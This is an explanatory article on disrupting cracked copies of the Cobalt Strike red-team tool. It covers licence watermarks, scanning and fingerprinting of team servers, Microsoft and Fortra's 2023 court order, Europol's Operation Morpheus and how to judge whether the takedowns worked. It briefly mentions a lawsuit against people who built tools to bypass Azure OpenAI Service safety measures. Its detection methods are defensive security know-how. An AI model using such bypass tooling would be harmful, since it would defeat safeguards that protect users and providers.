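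It isn't clear that the intruders of 2026 wanted Cobalt Strike. Three of the four products whose services Fortra disabled protect brands and email, so the attackers may have been after something else or may have taken whatever they could reach. An earlier breach shows that criminals already had other reasons to attack Fortra's products. Thieves took personal information, including health-related data, from millions of Americans, and in September 2025 a Florida court approved a $20 million settlement in litigation over Fortra's file-transfer software. Law360's *In re Fortra File Transfer Software Data Security Breach Litigation* (2024) links the breach to a Russian ransomware group.

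Stricter vetting can encourage theft, because criminals gain more from stealing a current copy when it is harder to buy one. A vendor that tightens its sales checks therefore also needs to strengthen its own defences. AI companies that reserve their most capable models for approved users have reason to expect intruders too.

Fortra's customers are targets too. Each keeps a working copy of the program and a valid authorisation file on its machines, and a thief who takes both can avoid Fortra's background check. Microsoft said in 2023 that Fortra helps customers find out whether their licences have been compromised. That is easier for Fortra than protecting the machines on which thousands of testers keep the program.

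## Finding unlicensed servers without flagging lawful ones

A cracked copy of Cobalt Strike never has to contact Fortra, but its team server has to respond to the Beacons it controls. If the server is on the public internet, other people can also connect to it and see how it responds. Defenders have found illicit servers this way for years. It is harder to tell whether a criminal is running the server, because a red team's server responds in much the same way.

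Recorded Future asked first whether an address was running Cobalt Strike, and then how likely its operator was to be malicious. Scanning mostly helps answer the first question. To answer the second, investigators have needed evidence from victims, other companies and, most importantly, Fortra's licence records.

### Recognising a team server

A scanner connects to an address and compares the reply with those of known servers. *BotScan* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for servers controlling hacked household and office devices, not Cobalt Strike, but the principle is the same. The scanner first finds addresses with at least one open port, a numbered channel on which a machine accepts connections. It then tries the ports in order of how often known command-and-control servers have used them. Because some servers send the first message and others wait for the infected machine to send it,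 the scanner listens for five seconds before moving on. Finally, it compares the reply with stored examples, allowing for parts that change every time, such as timestamps.

Cobalt Strike servers were once fairly easy to recognise. By early 2019 the security company Fox-IT had published a way to identify them, and defenders also knew to look for a standard port and encryption certificate. The maker released a patch, but Recorded Future found that most operators had not installed it, so the published method kept working. A missing patch was also a hint that the operator had no access to official updates, though paying customers put off updates too.

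In 2021 Recorded Future reported that many attackers still used Cobalt Strike's default settings. More advanced groups customised theirs, though they sometimes left some components unchanged. Scanning therefore finds careless operators more easily, so its results probably under-represent the most capable criminals and spies.

The variety among Cobalt Strike's users also makes scanning harder. *Active TLS Stack Fingerprinting* (2022) tested whether servers could be recognised by how they set up encrypted connections. Its sample had only six fingerprints among 127 servers belonging to QakBot, a malware family, but nine among 11 Cobalt Strike servers. Encryption behaviour alone singled out one of the 11, and adding the line that identifies a web server's software raised that to five. The sample is tiny, but one would expect such variety in a product that thousands of people configure for themselves.

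### Evidence from victims and other companies

Beacon needs an address to report to, so a copy recovered from a victim's machine can lead investigators to a server that no scan has found. Microsoft has many such copies because its antivirus program, Defender, treats every version of Cobalt Strike as malware, licensed or not, according to Jason Lyons, the Microsoft investigator who proposed the operation against cracked copies, in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Disrupting Cracked Cobalt Strike* (2024). This policy makes sense for antivirus software, since a network's owner can ask whether hired testers set off the alarm, but it would be a poor basis for taking a stranger's server offline.

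The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation, scans the whole internet every day. According to a 2024 presentation by Shadowserver, it also runs decoy computers that appear vulnerable and records who attacks them. It collects malicious software, often more than a million samples a day, and runs it to see what it does. It locates victims using sinkholes, which are servers that receive traffic redirected from infected machines.

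Shadowserver shares its findings in free daily reports. More than 9,000 organisations and 201 national response teams subscribed to them in 2024, according to its review of that year. A hosting company can therefore learn about a suspicious server on its own network without paying a security firm or waiting for the police.

Shadowserver was one of five private partners that Europol named in Operation Morpheus, along with Trellix, BAE Systems Digital Intelligence, Spamhaus and abuse.ch. The partners contributed scanning, telemetry and analysis, and passed their findings to the police through a shared database, the Malware Information Sharing Platform. According to Europol's announcement, on Fortra's site, the whole investigation involved more than 730 pieces of intelligence, containing almost 1.2 million indicators of compromise. An indicator is any trace that can point to an intrusion, such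 as a network address or the fingerprint of a file.

In the final week the police flagged 690 addresses. The gap between the two figures gives some idea of how much sorting it takes to find targets among the tips, but it doesn't mean that the other indicators were wrong. Many could have described files or servers that were already gone.

### Google's rules of 2022, and what detection uses now

In November 2022 Google released 165 rules for recognising components of cracked copies. Its researchers had analysed all 34 cracked versions they could find. The Hacker News (2022) reported that these ran from version 1.44, released in November 2012, to version 4.7, and included 275 different copies of the main program file. According to Security Affairs, each version also contained roughly 10 to 100 templates for the programs an attacker places on a victim's machine. ITPro's *Google Cloud Platform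 now automatically detects highly common ransomware dropper* reported that the rules covered more than 300 such programs.

The rules use YARA, a common format for describing patterns in files. Google made them open source so security companies could build them into their products. The rules match files, so they can help a company find Beacon on a laptop but cannot find the team server by themselves.

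Google wanted to catch criminals without disturbing lawful testers. Its engineer Greg Sinclair, quoted in Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers*, said the team had deliberately targeted "only the non-current versions" and left alone the version paying customers were using. Google could therefore use the exact version number as a rough test of whether someone had a licence.

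The newest cracked version in Google's collection was 4.7, already close to the official release at the time, 4.7.2. Seven months earlier, Fortra had seen no credible crack of version 4.5, so the pirates had been catching up. Two years later, suspicious servers were running the current version, 4.10. *Rare Watermark Links Cobalt Strike 4.10 Team Servers to Ongoing Suspicious Activity* describes a group of these servers that appeared in scans on 19 November 2024, four months after that version came out. Their web addresses imitated well-known brands, though an authorised red team might do the same to test a client's staff.

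An old version has also become weaker evidence that a server is unlicensed. The mass revocation that Harrison announced in December 2026 left existing installations running, so for a while a lawful server may run an outdated version with a revoked key.

Investigators now use the version as one clue among several. Shadowserver scans daily for Cobalt Strike and similar tools, and Fortra and Microsoft have automated much of the process of identifying and verifying servers. Bob Erdman of Fortra told Cybersecurity Dive in March 2025 that takedowns had become quicker largely because of this automation.

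Other research focuses on the victim's network. *Striking Back At Cobalt* (2025) tries to detect disguised Cobalt Strike channels from metadata, meaning facts about the traffic other than its content. This approach suits Cobalt Strike because its traffic is usually encrypted. It also gives a network's owner a chance of noticing a Beacon whose server nobody has identified.

### From a suspected address to a verified one

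Microsoft began with its own cloud service, Azure. Lyons admitted that it would have been embarrassing to send takedown notices to other providers while Microsoft was hosting cracked copies itself. Rodel Finones, a Microsoft reverse engineer, built a crawler that connected to every active, public-facing Cobalt Strike server on Azure and later on the wider internet.

The crawler took suspected addresses from Defender, from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and from RiskIQ, a threat-intelligence company that Microsoft owns. It contacted each server, confirmed that the server was running Cobalt Strike, downloaded a Beacon and extracted the watermark. A downloaded Beacon is much stronger evidence that a server is running Cobalt Strike than replies that merely resemble a team server's.

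At first Microsoft had to interpret the watermarks without Fortra's help. Its investigators counted how often each number appeared, presumably because one customer's number should not turn up on many unrelated servers. Some numbers were obviously fake. The team also catalogued watermarks from attacks on Microsoft's customers. It tried to buy a copy of Cobalt Strike to study, but Fortra refused. "We don't just sell to anybody who wants it," Erdman later told Microsoft.

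Lyons said all this was a theoretical exercise until Fortra joined in early 2023. Fortra supplied a list of more than 200 watermarks it considered illegitimate, linked to 3,500 unauthorised servers. The list included watermarks from compromised licences as well as fake ones. Only Fortra could check whether it had issued a watermark and whether the customer had since lost control of it. During the investigation, the two companies analysed about 50,000 different cracked copies.

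Christopher Coy, who built the system for notifying hosting providers, checked that each server with a bad watermark belonged to the attackers and not to a business they had broken into. Criminals often run their tools on other people's machines, so taking one offline could harm a victim. Richard Boscovich, a lawyer at Microsoft, described a process, later automated, in which police could ask the companies to wait if removing a server would disrupt a criminal case. The hosting provider received an abuse notice only after these steps.

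This arrangement depends heavily on Fortra's list, which outsiders can't check because the company keeps its customer records private. The incident of late 2026 is therefore a concern for detection as well as sales. There is no public evidence that the intruders gained the means to issue licences, but if they did, their copies might carry licence numbers that look genuine.

The reissue complicates the list of lawful watermarks even if nothing was stolen. Every new authorisation file gets a new watermark, so Fortra has to recognise the new ones immediately and keep accepting the old ones until those licences expire. A partner using last month's list would wrongly suspect customers who had upgraded since then.

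### How the checks go wrong

The most obvious error is to flag an authorised test. Shadowserver sends network owners a daily *Post-Exploitation Framework Report* about tools like Cobalt Strike. Shadowserver tries to leave out servers that belong to lawful red teams but warns that this may not always be possible. As of September 2024 it attempted this only for Cobalt Strike. It didn't give a reason, but Cobalt Strike is unusual in having a licence number that someone can look up. Sliver, another tool in the report, is free, so there is no customer list to check against.

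Shadowserver asks recipients to act if the tool is "not in legitimate use", which leaves the last check to the network owner. A company can ask its own security team, but a hosting provider has only its customer's word, and a criminal will also say the server is for testing. If the provider shuts down a real red team's server, the testers lose contact with the machines they were working on and the client loses part of an exercise it has paid for. The testers can set up another server, but the interruption may ruin a test that depended on weeks of undetected access.

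Even a perfect licence check would misjudge some cases, because a licence is only a proxy for the target's permission.

A notice can also target a lawful server if the evidence is out of date. Cloud companies reuse addresses, so one that a criminal gives up on Monday may belong to an online shop by Thursday, and a notice sent on Friday would be aimed at the shop. Shadowserver's reports give the time of each probe, so a provider can check its records to see who was renting the address then. The safest remedy is to contact the server again just before sending the notice and confirm that it still supplies a Beacon with the same watermark.

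Scanning can't find every server. Finones's crawler could reach only public-facing ones, and criminals have good reason to keep theirs from responding to unknown connections. Erdman said that people using unauthorised copies had begun to warn each other about being exposed on the internet and found by the campaign, and some presumably acted on the warnings. Beacons recovered from victims can reveal some of the servers that scans miss, but usually only after an attack.

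Neither Microsoft nor Fortra has given an error rate in its accounts of the operation. When the podcast's host asked whether anyone had contested a takedown, Boscovich replied "Not domestically", meaning within the reach of American courts. This is mildly reassuring, since a security firm that wrongly lost a server would have had grounds to complain, but the firm might have rented another server because that was quicker than contesting a federal court order.

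### An invented example

Suppose scanners can see 1,000 Cobalt Strike servers, 800 unlicensed and 200 lawful. A test catches 95% of the unlicensed servers and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful ones. It therefore flags 760 unlicensed servers and 4 lawful ones, so 99.5% of its flags are correct.

Now suppose that takedowns reduce the unlicensed servers to 160 and leave the lawful ones unaffected. All these figures are invented, although the 80% fall matches the one Fortra reported for unauthorised copies.

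| | Before the takedowns | After the takedowns |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed servers | 800 | 160 |
| Lawful servers | 200 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 760 | 152 |
| Wrong flags | 4 | 4 |
| Unlicensed servers missed | 40 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99.5% | 97.4% |

The test is as accurate as it was and still wrongly flags four lawful servers. But one flag in 39 is now wrong, compared with one in 191 before, because there are fewer unlicensed servers and the same number of lawful ones. With U unlicensed and L lawful servers, the share of correct flags is 0.95U ÷ (0.95U + 0.02L), which falls as U falls. If only 20 unlicensed servers were left, the test would flag 19 of them and 4 lawful ones, so about one flag in six would be wrong.

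To get back to one wrong flag in 191 after the fall to 160, the investigators would have to wrongly flag only 0.4% of lawful servers instead of 2%. The test might also catch a smaller share of the unlicensed servers, since the criminals who survive a round of takedowns are likely to be better at hiding, and that would make the remaining flags even less reliable.

A provider that got used to acting on every notice during the first big round should therefore become more careful as the campaign succeeds. It should also have more time for this, because the total number of flags in the example drops from 764 to 156. The same staff could spend almost five times as long on each flag, and could phone a security firm before cutting off its server.

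## Taking servers offline by court order and police operation

After confirming that a server was running a cracked copy, investigators still needed someone who could disconnect it. Criminals mostly rent their servers and internet addresses from hosting companies, and their domain names depend on a registry, the organisation that keeps the master list for an ending such as .com. Microsoft and Fortra had no power over hosting companies or registries until 2023, when an American court gave them some. In 2024 a group of police forces combined their own powers with requests to hosting companies.

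### Who sued, and whom

Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, a team of investigators and lawyers, has filed civil suits against malware operators since 2008. Microsoft and Fortra both sued in this case because criminals had misused their code. The third plaintiff, Health-ISAC, had about 800 member organisations in healthcare. It owned none of the code, but it could tell the judge about hospitals that had cancelled surgery and diverted ambulances. Judges consider the harm a delay would do and the public interest when deciding whether to grant an emergency order, and disrupted patient care is more persuasive on both points than lost licence fees.

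The plaintiffs did not know the defendants' names, so they sued John Does 1 to 16, using the American courts' usual placeholder for an unknown person. According to Microsoft, each of the 16 was a distinct threat group. SecurityWeek's *Technical, Legal Action Taken to Prevent Abuse of Cobalt Strike, Microsoft Software* lists members of the ransomware gangs Conti, LockBit and BlackCat, members of the cybercrime group Evil Corp, and brokers who break into networks and sell the access. Conti had already broken up by then, but its former members could still have been running servers for someone else.

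Microsoft's earlier operations had each targeted a single botnet, a network of infected machines under one operator's control. Jason Lyons wanted the new one to target something that many gangs used. Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023) described the case as Microsoft's first against a tool rather than a particular group, and noted that private companies rarely go to court on their own over hackers' tools.

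### The legal claims

*Microsoft and Fortra go after cracked Cobalt Strike versions* (Cimpanu, 2023) reported that the court documents centred on racketeering and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law. In its own account, Microsoft also said the groups had broken terms of service.

| Claim | Facts behind it | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in Fortra's code | Criminals copied, altered and ran Cobalt Strike without a licence | Covered every unlicensed server, whatever its operator had done with it |
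| Copyright in Microsoft's code | Malware contained code from Microsoft's development kits and programming interfaces, and in some attacks it disabled antivirus software | Gave Microsoft its own rights to defend |
| Breach of terms of service | The groups used the companies' software for purposes the terms forbid | Supported the argument that they had no permission to use the code |
| Racketeering | Ransomware developers, extortionists, people who lured victims and sellers of cracked copies worked together for profit | Joined 16 groups in one case |

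Copyright suited a case about attacks on hospitals because Cobalt Strike is a dual-use tool. The plaintiffs had to show only that each server was running an unlicensed copy, without proving what it had done to a victim. Fortra's list of bad watermarks helped them do that. A tester with a proper contract but a pirated copy would also lose the server and have no good answer to the copyright claim.

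Copyright also gives American hosting companies a strong reason to cooperate. The 1998 law protects a host from liability for its customers' infringements as long as it removes the material promptly when the owner complains. Section 230, a separate law, protects online companies from most lawsuits over what their users publish, but not from intellectual property claims. A host that ignores a copyright notice therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one that ignores an ordinary complaint about malware. The 1998 law also forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, and cracking a licence check appears to fit that description.

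Microsoft's copyright claim was less straightforward than Fortra's because it involved programming interfaces, the standard commands through which one program uses another. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that Google made fair use of Oracle's interface code when it copied thousands of lines for its Android phone software. The ruling depended heavily on Google having built something new and useful for programmers, which a ransomware gang would struggle to argue it had done. The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast discussed that case and Section 230 in explaining why Microsoft relied on copyright.

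The case relied on copyright, which limits what others can learn from it. Sliver is a free tool whose licence lets anyone copy and run it. A gang that attacks a hospital with Sliver commits serious crimes but generally doesn't infringe copyright. A plaintiff would have to show what the gang did with each server, and no vendor could supply a list of forbidden copies.

The plaintiffs' most ambitious claim was racketeering. Congress passed the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act in 1970 with the Mafia in mind, but private victims can also sue under it if they show an enterprise and a pattern of crimes. Companies that have used it against hackers have relied on crimes such as computer intrusion, wire fraud and identity theft, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. In this case, the plaintiffs argued that the defendants formed a ransomware-as-a-service business, in which developers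 supply ransomware to other criminals who carry out the attacks. They linked cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to eight ransomware families. Richard Boscovich, who designed Microsoft's legal strategy against malware, had never before used a racketeering law against several criminal groups at once.

The choice of court probably helped. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether private plaintiffs can get an injunction under this law, but the one that covers New York ruled in 2016 that they can, in a dispute between Chevron and the lawyer Steven Donziger. Anonymous criminals rarely send a lawyer to court, but a good one could have attacked the claim. LockBit and BlackCat were competitors, and using the same pirated program does not make rivals a single enterprise.

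Lawfare found trademark claims in nearly every such suit by Microsoft, Google and Meta since 2010, often because criminals had imitated a company's brand to fool its customers. Criminals using Cobalt Strike had less need to imitate a brand, because their victims usually never knew the program was there.

### An order without warning

A defendant normally hears about a lawsuit before a judge orders anything, but in this case a warning would have given the operators a chance to move their servers and keep control of their victims' machines. American federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if the plaintiff gives specific facts showing that serious and irreparable harm would happen before the defendant could be heard. The plaintiff's lawyer must also explain why the defendant should get no notice. The court can keep the whole case secret until the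 plaintiff has carried out the order.

A temporary restraining order lasts 14 days, and the court can extend it once for the same period without the defendant's consent. In *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued one on 30 May and a week later extended it to 27 June, the full four weeks allowed. Google had invoked the federal rule on restraining orders and the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue the orders they need to make their rulings effective. Courts have used the Act to require help from companies that have done nothing wrong, which matters in a case about servers because the hosts and registries that have to act are not the defendants.

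The plaintiffs must then ask the judge for a longer-lasting order, and the defendants can object. A more recent Microsoft case, over the malware families Amadey and StealC, went through these steps in less than four weeks. On 11 June 2026 the court temporarily sealed the case and issued a restraining order. It changed the order two weeks later and granted a preliminary injunction on 7 July. Microsoft has put the court papers online with its lawyers' contact details, so anyone who believes the order is wrong can read it and respond.

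Few defendants appear in court to contest these cases. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), a botnet case from 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, which later handled the Cobalt Strike case, granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction in part. A default judgment against a defendant who never appeared has full legal force. But because nobody has argued the other side, it is little evidence of whether a theory such as the racketeering claim would survive a real defence.

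The Cobalt Strike plaintiffs planned to do the same. Amy Hogan-Burney, who then ran the Digital Crimes Unit, said they would seek a permanent injunction after the restraining order because they expected the criminals to look for new hosts, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft, Fortra get court order to disrupt Cobalt Strike*. She called the approach "advanced persistent disruption", a play on "advanced persistent threat", the industry's name for patient, usually state-backed intruders.

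A suit against unknown people can also help identify them. In the Amadey and StealC case, the court approved early discovery, which lets a plaintiff demand records from companies such as hosts and payment firms before the case has properly begun. In February 2025, Microsoft publicly named four previously unknown defendants in its suit against people who had built tools to bypass the safety measures of its Azure OpenAI Service. That suit included copyright, racketeering, computer-fraud and trademark claims, so Microsoft has already used much of the Cobalt Strike strategy to protect an AI service.

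### How Microsoft took over the domains

Many Beacons find their team server by its domain name. The infected machine looks up the name, receives a numerical address and connects to it. Whoever controls the record for that name can therefore choose which server the Beacon connects to.

When the judge signed the order, Christopher Coy worked with the registries to seize the domain names. Microsoft redirected 153 American domains to its own sinkhole. The Beacons kept requesting instructions, but the requests now went to Microsoft's computers, so the criminals could no longer use those domains to send commands.

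The calls also showed Microsoft the internet address of each infected network. Microsoft could pass these addresses to internet providers and to national computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with attacks, so that the victims could be warned. A sinkhole does not remove Beacon from the infected machines, and the intruders keep any files they have stolen and any other way in that they have set up.

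Governments use the technique too. In *United States' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* (2017), the U.S. Department of Justice asked a federal court in Alaska for permission to redirect a botnet's domains to substitute servers. It made the request in secret and used the same kind of restraining order, but the case had a named defendant, Peter Levashov.

A Beacon that connects directly to a numerical address never looks up a domain name, so seizing domains does not affect it. To take the servers at those addresses offline, the plaintiffs needed the hosting companies to act. Microsoft sent notices to have more than 1,900 addresses around the world taken down. By its own account, Microsoft seized domains and asked other companies to deal with the addresses, so Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of Health-ISAC, probably overstated the order's reach when he said it would let Microsoft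 "take ownership of" addresses as well as domains.

Fortra had already sent hundreds of copyright notices without a court order. Bob Erdman told The Record that the new action let the company greatly expand its disruption through civil enforcement. Axios reported that the order allowed further takedowns as criminals developed new infrastructure, so the plaintiffs did not need a new lawsuit for each new server. Christopher Glyer, a Microsoft researcher quoted by TechTarget, thought this continuing authority was the main benefit. Criminals reuse the same servers against several victims, so a surprise takedown can interrupt more than one attack.

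### Where American jurisdiction ended

Microsoft seized all the malicious .com and .net domains within 24 hours of the court order. The American company Verisign runs the registries for both endings, so a US court can order it to redirect any of these domains even if the criminal and the server are in Russia, but the court has no such power over .ru domains.

For IP addresses, the location of the hosting company mattered more. American hosts received notices backed by a court order. Microsoft also planned to notify providers in Latin America and the European Union, according to Axios, but an order from a New York court does not bind companies there. A foreign host might still act because its contracts forbid crime, a national response team asked it to, or local copyright law gave it a reason. American racketeering law has little force with foreign hosts, but copyright is useful because nearly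 all countries belong to the Berne Convention and protect foreign works.

China and Russia also belong to the convention, but foreign companies have more trouble enforcing their rights there. A few months after the order, Microsoft reported that criminals were moving their servers to those two countries from the United States, where hosts respond quickly to copyright notices. Boscovich imagined them deciding that an American server was not worth setting up if it would be gone "within two to three days".

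### Operation Morpheus

The police investigation involved more countries from the start. Britain's National Crime Agency led it with the FBI, the Australian Federal Police, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the Dutch national police and Poland's Central Cybercrime Bureau. The Hacker News' *Cobalt Strike Servers* (2024) also lists officials from Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland, Lithuania, Japan and South Korea, which brings the total to 13 countries. Europol coordinated the action from its headquarters in The Hague.

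Europol named five private partners, and Microsoft was not among them. Two of them, Spamhaus and abuse.ch, specialise in tracking malicious addresses. Spamhaus also publishes blocklists that many companies use to refuse email and other traffic, so a host that tolerates criminals risks having its honest customers' traffic blocked too.

The companies and the police exchanged information in real time through their shared database. The police got data from scans and customer networks that they could not have collected themselves, and the companies gained a partner that could get a warrant.

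| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Pieces of threat intelligence shared during the investigation | More than 730 |
| Indicators of compromise they contained | Almost 1.2 million |
| Addresses targeted in the week of 24–28 June 2024 | 690 |
| Internet service providers that hosted them | 129 |
| Countries where those providers were | 27 |
| Addresses down by the end of the week | 593 (86%) |
| Addresses not down by then | 97 (14%) |

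The NCA described the 690 as individual instances of malicious Cobalt Strike software. One group can run many servers, so the figure is not a count of groups, and neither agency estimated how many groups lost a server. The average is a little over five addresses per provider, but the NCA did not publish the distribution, and a few large hosts may have accounted for most of them.

Europol said the police also flagged domain names used by criminal groups, but it gave no number, so the total can't be compared with Microsoft's 153. The Hacker News reported that 590 addresses became inaccessible, rather than 593, probably because it rounded the figure.

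### Who disconnected the servers

The NCA said that police forces took servers down themselves and that abuse notices "amplified" this work. An abuse notice tells a hosting provider that criminals are using one of its addresses. Both the police and the private partners sent them. A host that responds to a notice usually just cuts off the customer. Either method takes the address offline, but the police may learn much more by taking down the server themselves, because they use legal powers in the country where it stands and may be able to copy or seize its contents.

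Neither agency said how many of the 593 addresses belonged in each category. Hosts seem to have done a large share of the work, since Europol says the police flagged the addresses for online service providers to disable the unlicensed copies. Europol has no power to block addresses itself, although heise online reported in *Europol operation Morpheus* that it blocked all 593. Europol supports national forces, and only they can use coercion.

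The locations of the addresses support the same conclusion. They were in 27 countries, but only 13 countries took part in the operation, so at least 14 of the countries hosting servers were outside it. Police in those countries may have helped without publicity, but the simplest way for the NCA to reach a hosting provider there was to send a notice.

The NCA did not explain what happened with the other 97 addresses. Some hosts may have refused to act or been slow. Criminals choose certain hosting companies because those companies ignore complaints, so a notice has little effect there. The count also stopped at the end of the week, so a host that acted the following Monday would still be counted as a failure. A list of the 97 by country and provider would show whether the problem was a few uncooperative companies or general slowness, and police could use it to decide where to press harder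 next time.

### No announced arrests

The NCA's announcement of 3 July 2024 and Europol's announcement both described servers, notices and shared intelligence, but neither mentioned an arrest, a charge or a home search. Microsoft said the 2023 case had led to criminal referrals, meaning it had passed evidence to prosecutors, but did not say what the prosecutors did with the evidence.

Police operations against cybercrime in the same period often did involve arrests. Fortune (2024) reported that police arrested four "high value" suspects in Operation Endgame in May 2024, a month before the Morpheus takedowns. Officers carried out searches in Ukraine, Portugal, the Netherlands and Armenia, took down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 domains. In the week that Microsoft announced its court order, police forces in 17 countries detained 119 people suspected of trading stolen logins on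 a site called Genesis Market. According to Cimpanu, the site's administrators remained free and promised a new website.

The difference makes sense because Endgame went after networks that spread ransomware through infected emails, each with its own operators, while Morpheus went after copies of one program that many unrelated groups used. A server address leads at best to a rented machine and a false name. To charge someone, the police would have to trace each group separately, often to a country that does not extradite its citizens.

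Arrests may also come later, from evidence on the servers or from investigations that the police did not want to reveal. Paul Foster, the NCA's director of threat leadership, called international disruptions of this kind "the most effective way to degrade the most harmful cyber criminals". His agency had just carried one out, and the announcement included no comparison with arrests to support the claim.

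### The two routes compared

The court and police routes had much in common. Fortra worked with both the court plaintiffs and the police, and the FBI and Europol assisted the civil case. The routes differed more in the authority behind a takedown and in what someone could do about a mistake.

| | Court order, 2023 | Operation Morpheus, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | From 2021 to March 2023 | From September 2021 to June 2024 |
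| Execution | All malicious .com and .net domains within 24 hours, then new servers as they appeared | 593 addresses within a week |
| Reach | Binding in the United States, voluntary elsewhere | Police powers in participating countries, notices elsewhere |
| Evidence | Sworn statements that persuaded a judge | Enough to persuade a host, or to meet national law where police acted themselves |
| Public record | Court papers, once the court unseals them | Announcements with totals |
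| Remedy for a mistake | Ask the court to change the order | Ask the host, or complain to the police force responsible |

The court order and the police operation each took about two years or more to prepare, so neither method is a quick response to a new threat. The court order had the advantage that the plaintiffs could keep using it. A gang that set up an American server in May 2023 could lose it under the order granted that March. The NCA said Fortra would keep working with the police to remove malicious copies, but the agency announced no standing legal power like the one in New York.

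Microsoft's civil case targeted more addresses than the NCA's operation, 1,900 against 690, but the two figures measure different things. Microsoft counted the notices it sent over the first few months and did not say how many hosts complied. The NCA counted addresses in one week and checked how many were offline by the end of it, so only its operation, Morpheus, has a published success rate.

Police powers are the clearest advantage of a police operation, and a private company could not have gathered forces from 13 countries. The police can also search homes and make arrests, although they announced neither in this case. A court order, however, can give private companies control of a whole set of domains at once, and those companies can act when the police are busy. This requires a rich and patient plaintiff. Microsoft had investigators, engineers and lawyers working on the case for two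 years, which most makers of security tools could not afford.

The court asked for more evidence than a host does. Microsoft's investigators had to write sworn declarations, and Mia Scavella-Little, a lawyer and former data scientist, helped them explain their technical findings in terms a judge could follow. But the judge heard only one side and did not need proof of who the defendants were. A host that receives an abuse notice can close an account for breaking the host's rules, without any finding that the customer committed a crime. Police who want to convict a person need far stronger evidence than is needed for either the court order or the account closure.

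The civil route is also more open in the end. Secrecy was necessary before the seizures, but court papers normally become public afterwards, and outsiders can then read the arguments, the evidence and the terms of the order. For Operation Morpheus, the police published press announcements that give totals but no list of addresses, breakdown by country or count of mistakes. They had reasons to withhold some of this, such as ongoing investigations, but a security company could not tell from the announcements whether the operation had affected lawful testers.

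Someone who wrongly loses a server under a US restraining order can ask the judge to lift or change the order on two days' notice, or less if the judge agrees. The plaintiffs also normally have to put up security, which can compensate anyone the order has wrongly restrained. If the host instead acted on an ordinary copyright notice, the customer can send a counter-notice, and the host can restore the material after about two weeks unless the copyright owner sues.

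After the police send an abuse notice, the customer can first turn to the hosting company's support desk. In the EU, the Digital Services Act has since February 2024 generally required hosts to give customers a reason when they suspend a service over illegal content. This helps a tester find out what happened, but it does not restore the server. A court order largely spares the host from having to choose between refusing a police notice, which may protect a criminal, and complying with it, which may break a contract with an honest customer.

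None of these remedies is fast enough for a red team in the middle of an exercise. A court filing could also reveal who hired the team, and that client may have wanted to keep the exercise secret from its own staff. Calling Fortra is probably the most practical course. It knows who holds the licence, took part in both campaigns, and could tell Microsoft or the police that the watermark belongs to a valid licence. A tester who uses a free tool has no such company to call.

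## Judging whether the takedowns worked

In March 2025, two years after the court order, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in the wild had fallen by 80%. Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 domains and redirected them to sinkholes. They had cut the average time between first detecting an illicit server and removing it to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

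Several other companies track Cobalt Strike, and most saw a decline by 2025 or 2026. They disagree about when the decline started, how large it was, and how many offenders switched to other tools.

### What Fortra counted

Fortra did not publish how many unauthorised copies it started with, how many were left or how it counted them. It is also unclear whether "copy" meant a team server found by a scan or a file on a website that offers pirated software, since Fortra pursues both. It probably meant servers, because Cybersecurity Dive explained the time to takedown in terms of servers running an unauthorised version.

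Before the court case, Fortra had linked 3,500 unauthorised servers to its list of bad watermarks. If Fortra used that number as its baseline, about 700 remained in March 2025, but this is a guess. Only Fortra can reliably tell a licensed copy from an unlicensed one, so no outsider could have produced the same figure. Fortra also sells the product and helped run the campaign, so it has two reasons to want a good result.

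The time to takedown is also an imperfect measure. Fortra gave no earlier average, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The measurement starts when somebody detects the server, so one that ran unnoticed for three months and went offline four days after its discovery would count as four days. A server that a host refuses to disconnect has no takedown date. Fortra has not explained how it treats such servers, and an average that left them out would describe only the cooperative hosts.

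Bob Erdman of Fortra told Cybersecurity Dive that the seized domains were "generally under U.S. jurisdiction", so few if any of the 200 were beyond the reach of American courts.

### Fewer servers online, but as many attempts

A scan finds the servers that are online at that moment. Their number depends on how many servers criminals set up and how long each one lasts:

live servers = new servers per week × average weeks online

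In an invented example, criminals set up 50 servers a week and each stays online for four weeks, so a scan finds 200. Investigators then speed up their takedowns so that each server lasts only one week, and a scan finds 50. The number of live servers has fallen by 75%, but the criminals are still setting up 50 a week.

| | Slow takedowns | Fast takedowns |
|---|---|---|
| New servers per week | 50 | 50 |
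| Average weeks online | 4 | 1 |
| Live servers at any time | 200 | 50 |
| Different servers seen in a year | 2,600 | 2,600 |

A company that adds up all the servers it sees in a year would report no change, and might even report an increase, because criminals who wanted to keep 200 servers online would now have to replace all 200 every week, or set up 10,400 a year. A large fall in Fortra's figure and a rise in another company's annual total could therefore both be correct.

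Shorter lifetimes can still protect victims if the server disappears before the attack is finished. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response business, reports that in 2025 intruders had been inside for a median of seven days when they revealed themselves to the victim, often through a ransom demand. Even if investigators had spotted the attackers' server on the day of the break-in, a takedown six days later would have come too late for many of these victims, and one after 13 days would have come too late for most. Both would have come too late to stop the Ryuk attack of 2020, which took 29 hours.

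Censys' *2025 State of the Internet* (2025) contains the only independent measurement of how long the servers last. Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet, followed Cobalt Strike servers for the 30 days of April 2025, the month after Fortra's announcement. The median server was online for five days and the average was 11.2 days. These results are roughly consistent with Fortra's figures, but Censys measured total time online for lawful servers as well as criminal ones, and a red team may shut down its own server at the end of a job. The true average must also be longer, because Censys counted a server that had been running since January as lasting 30 days at most.

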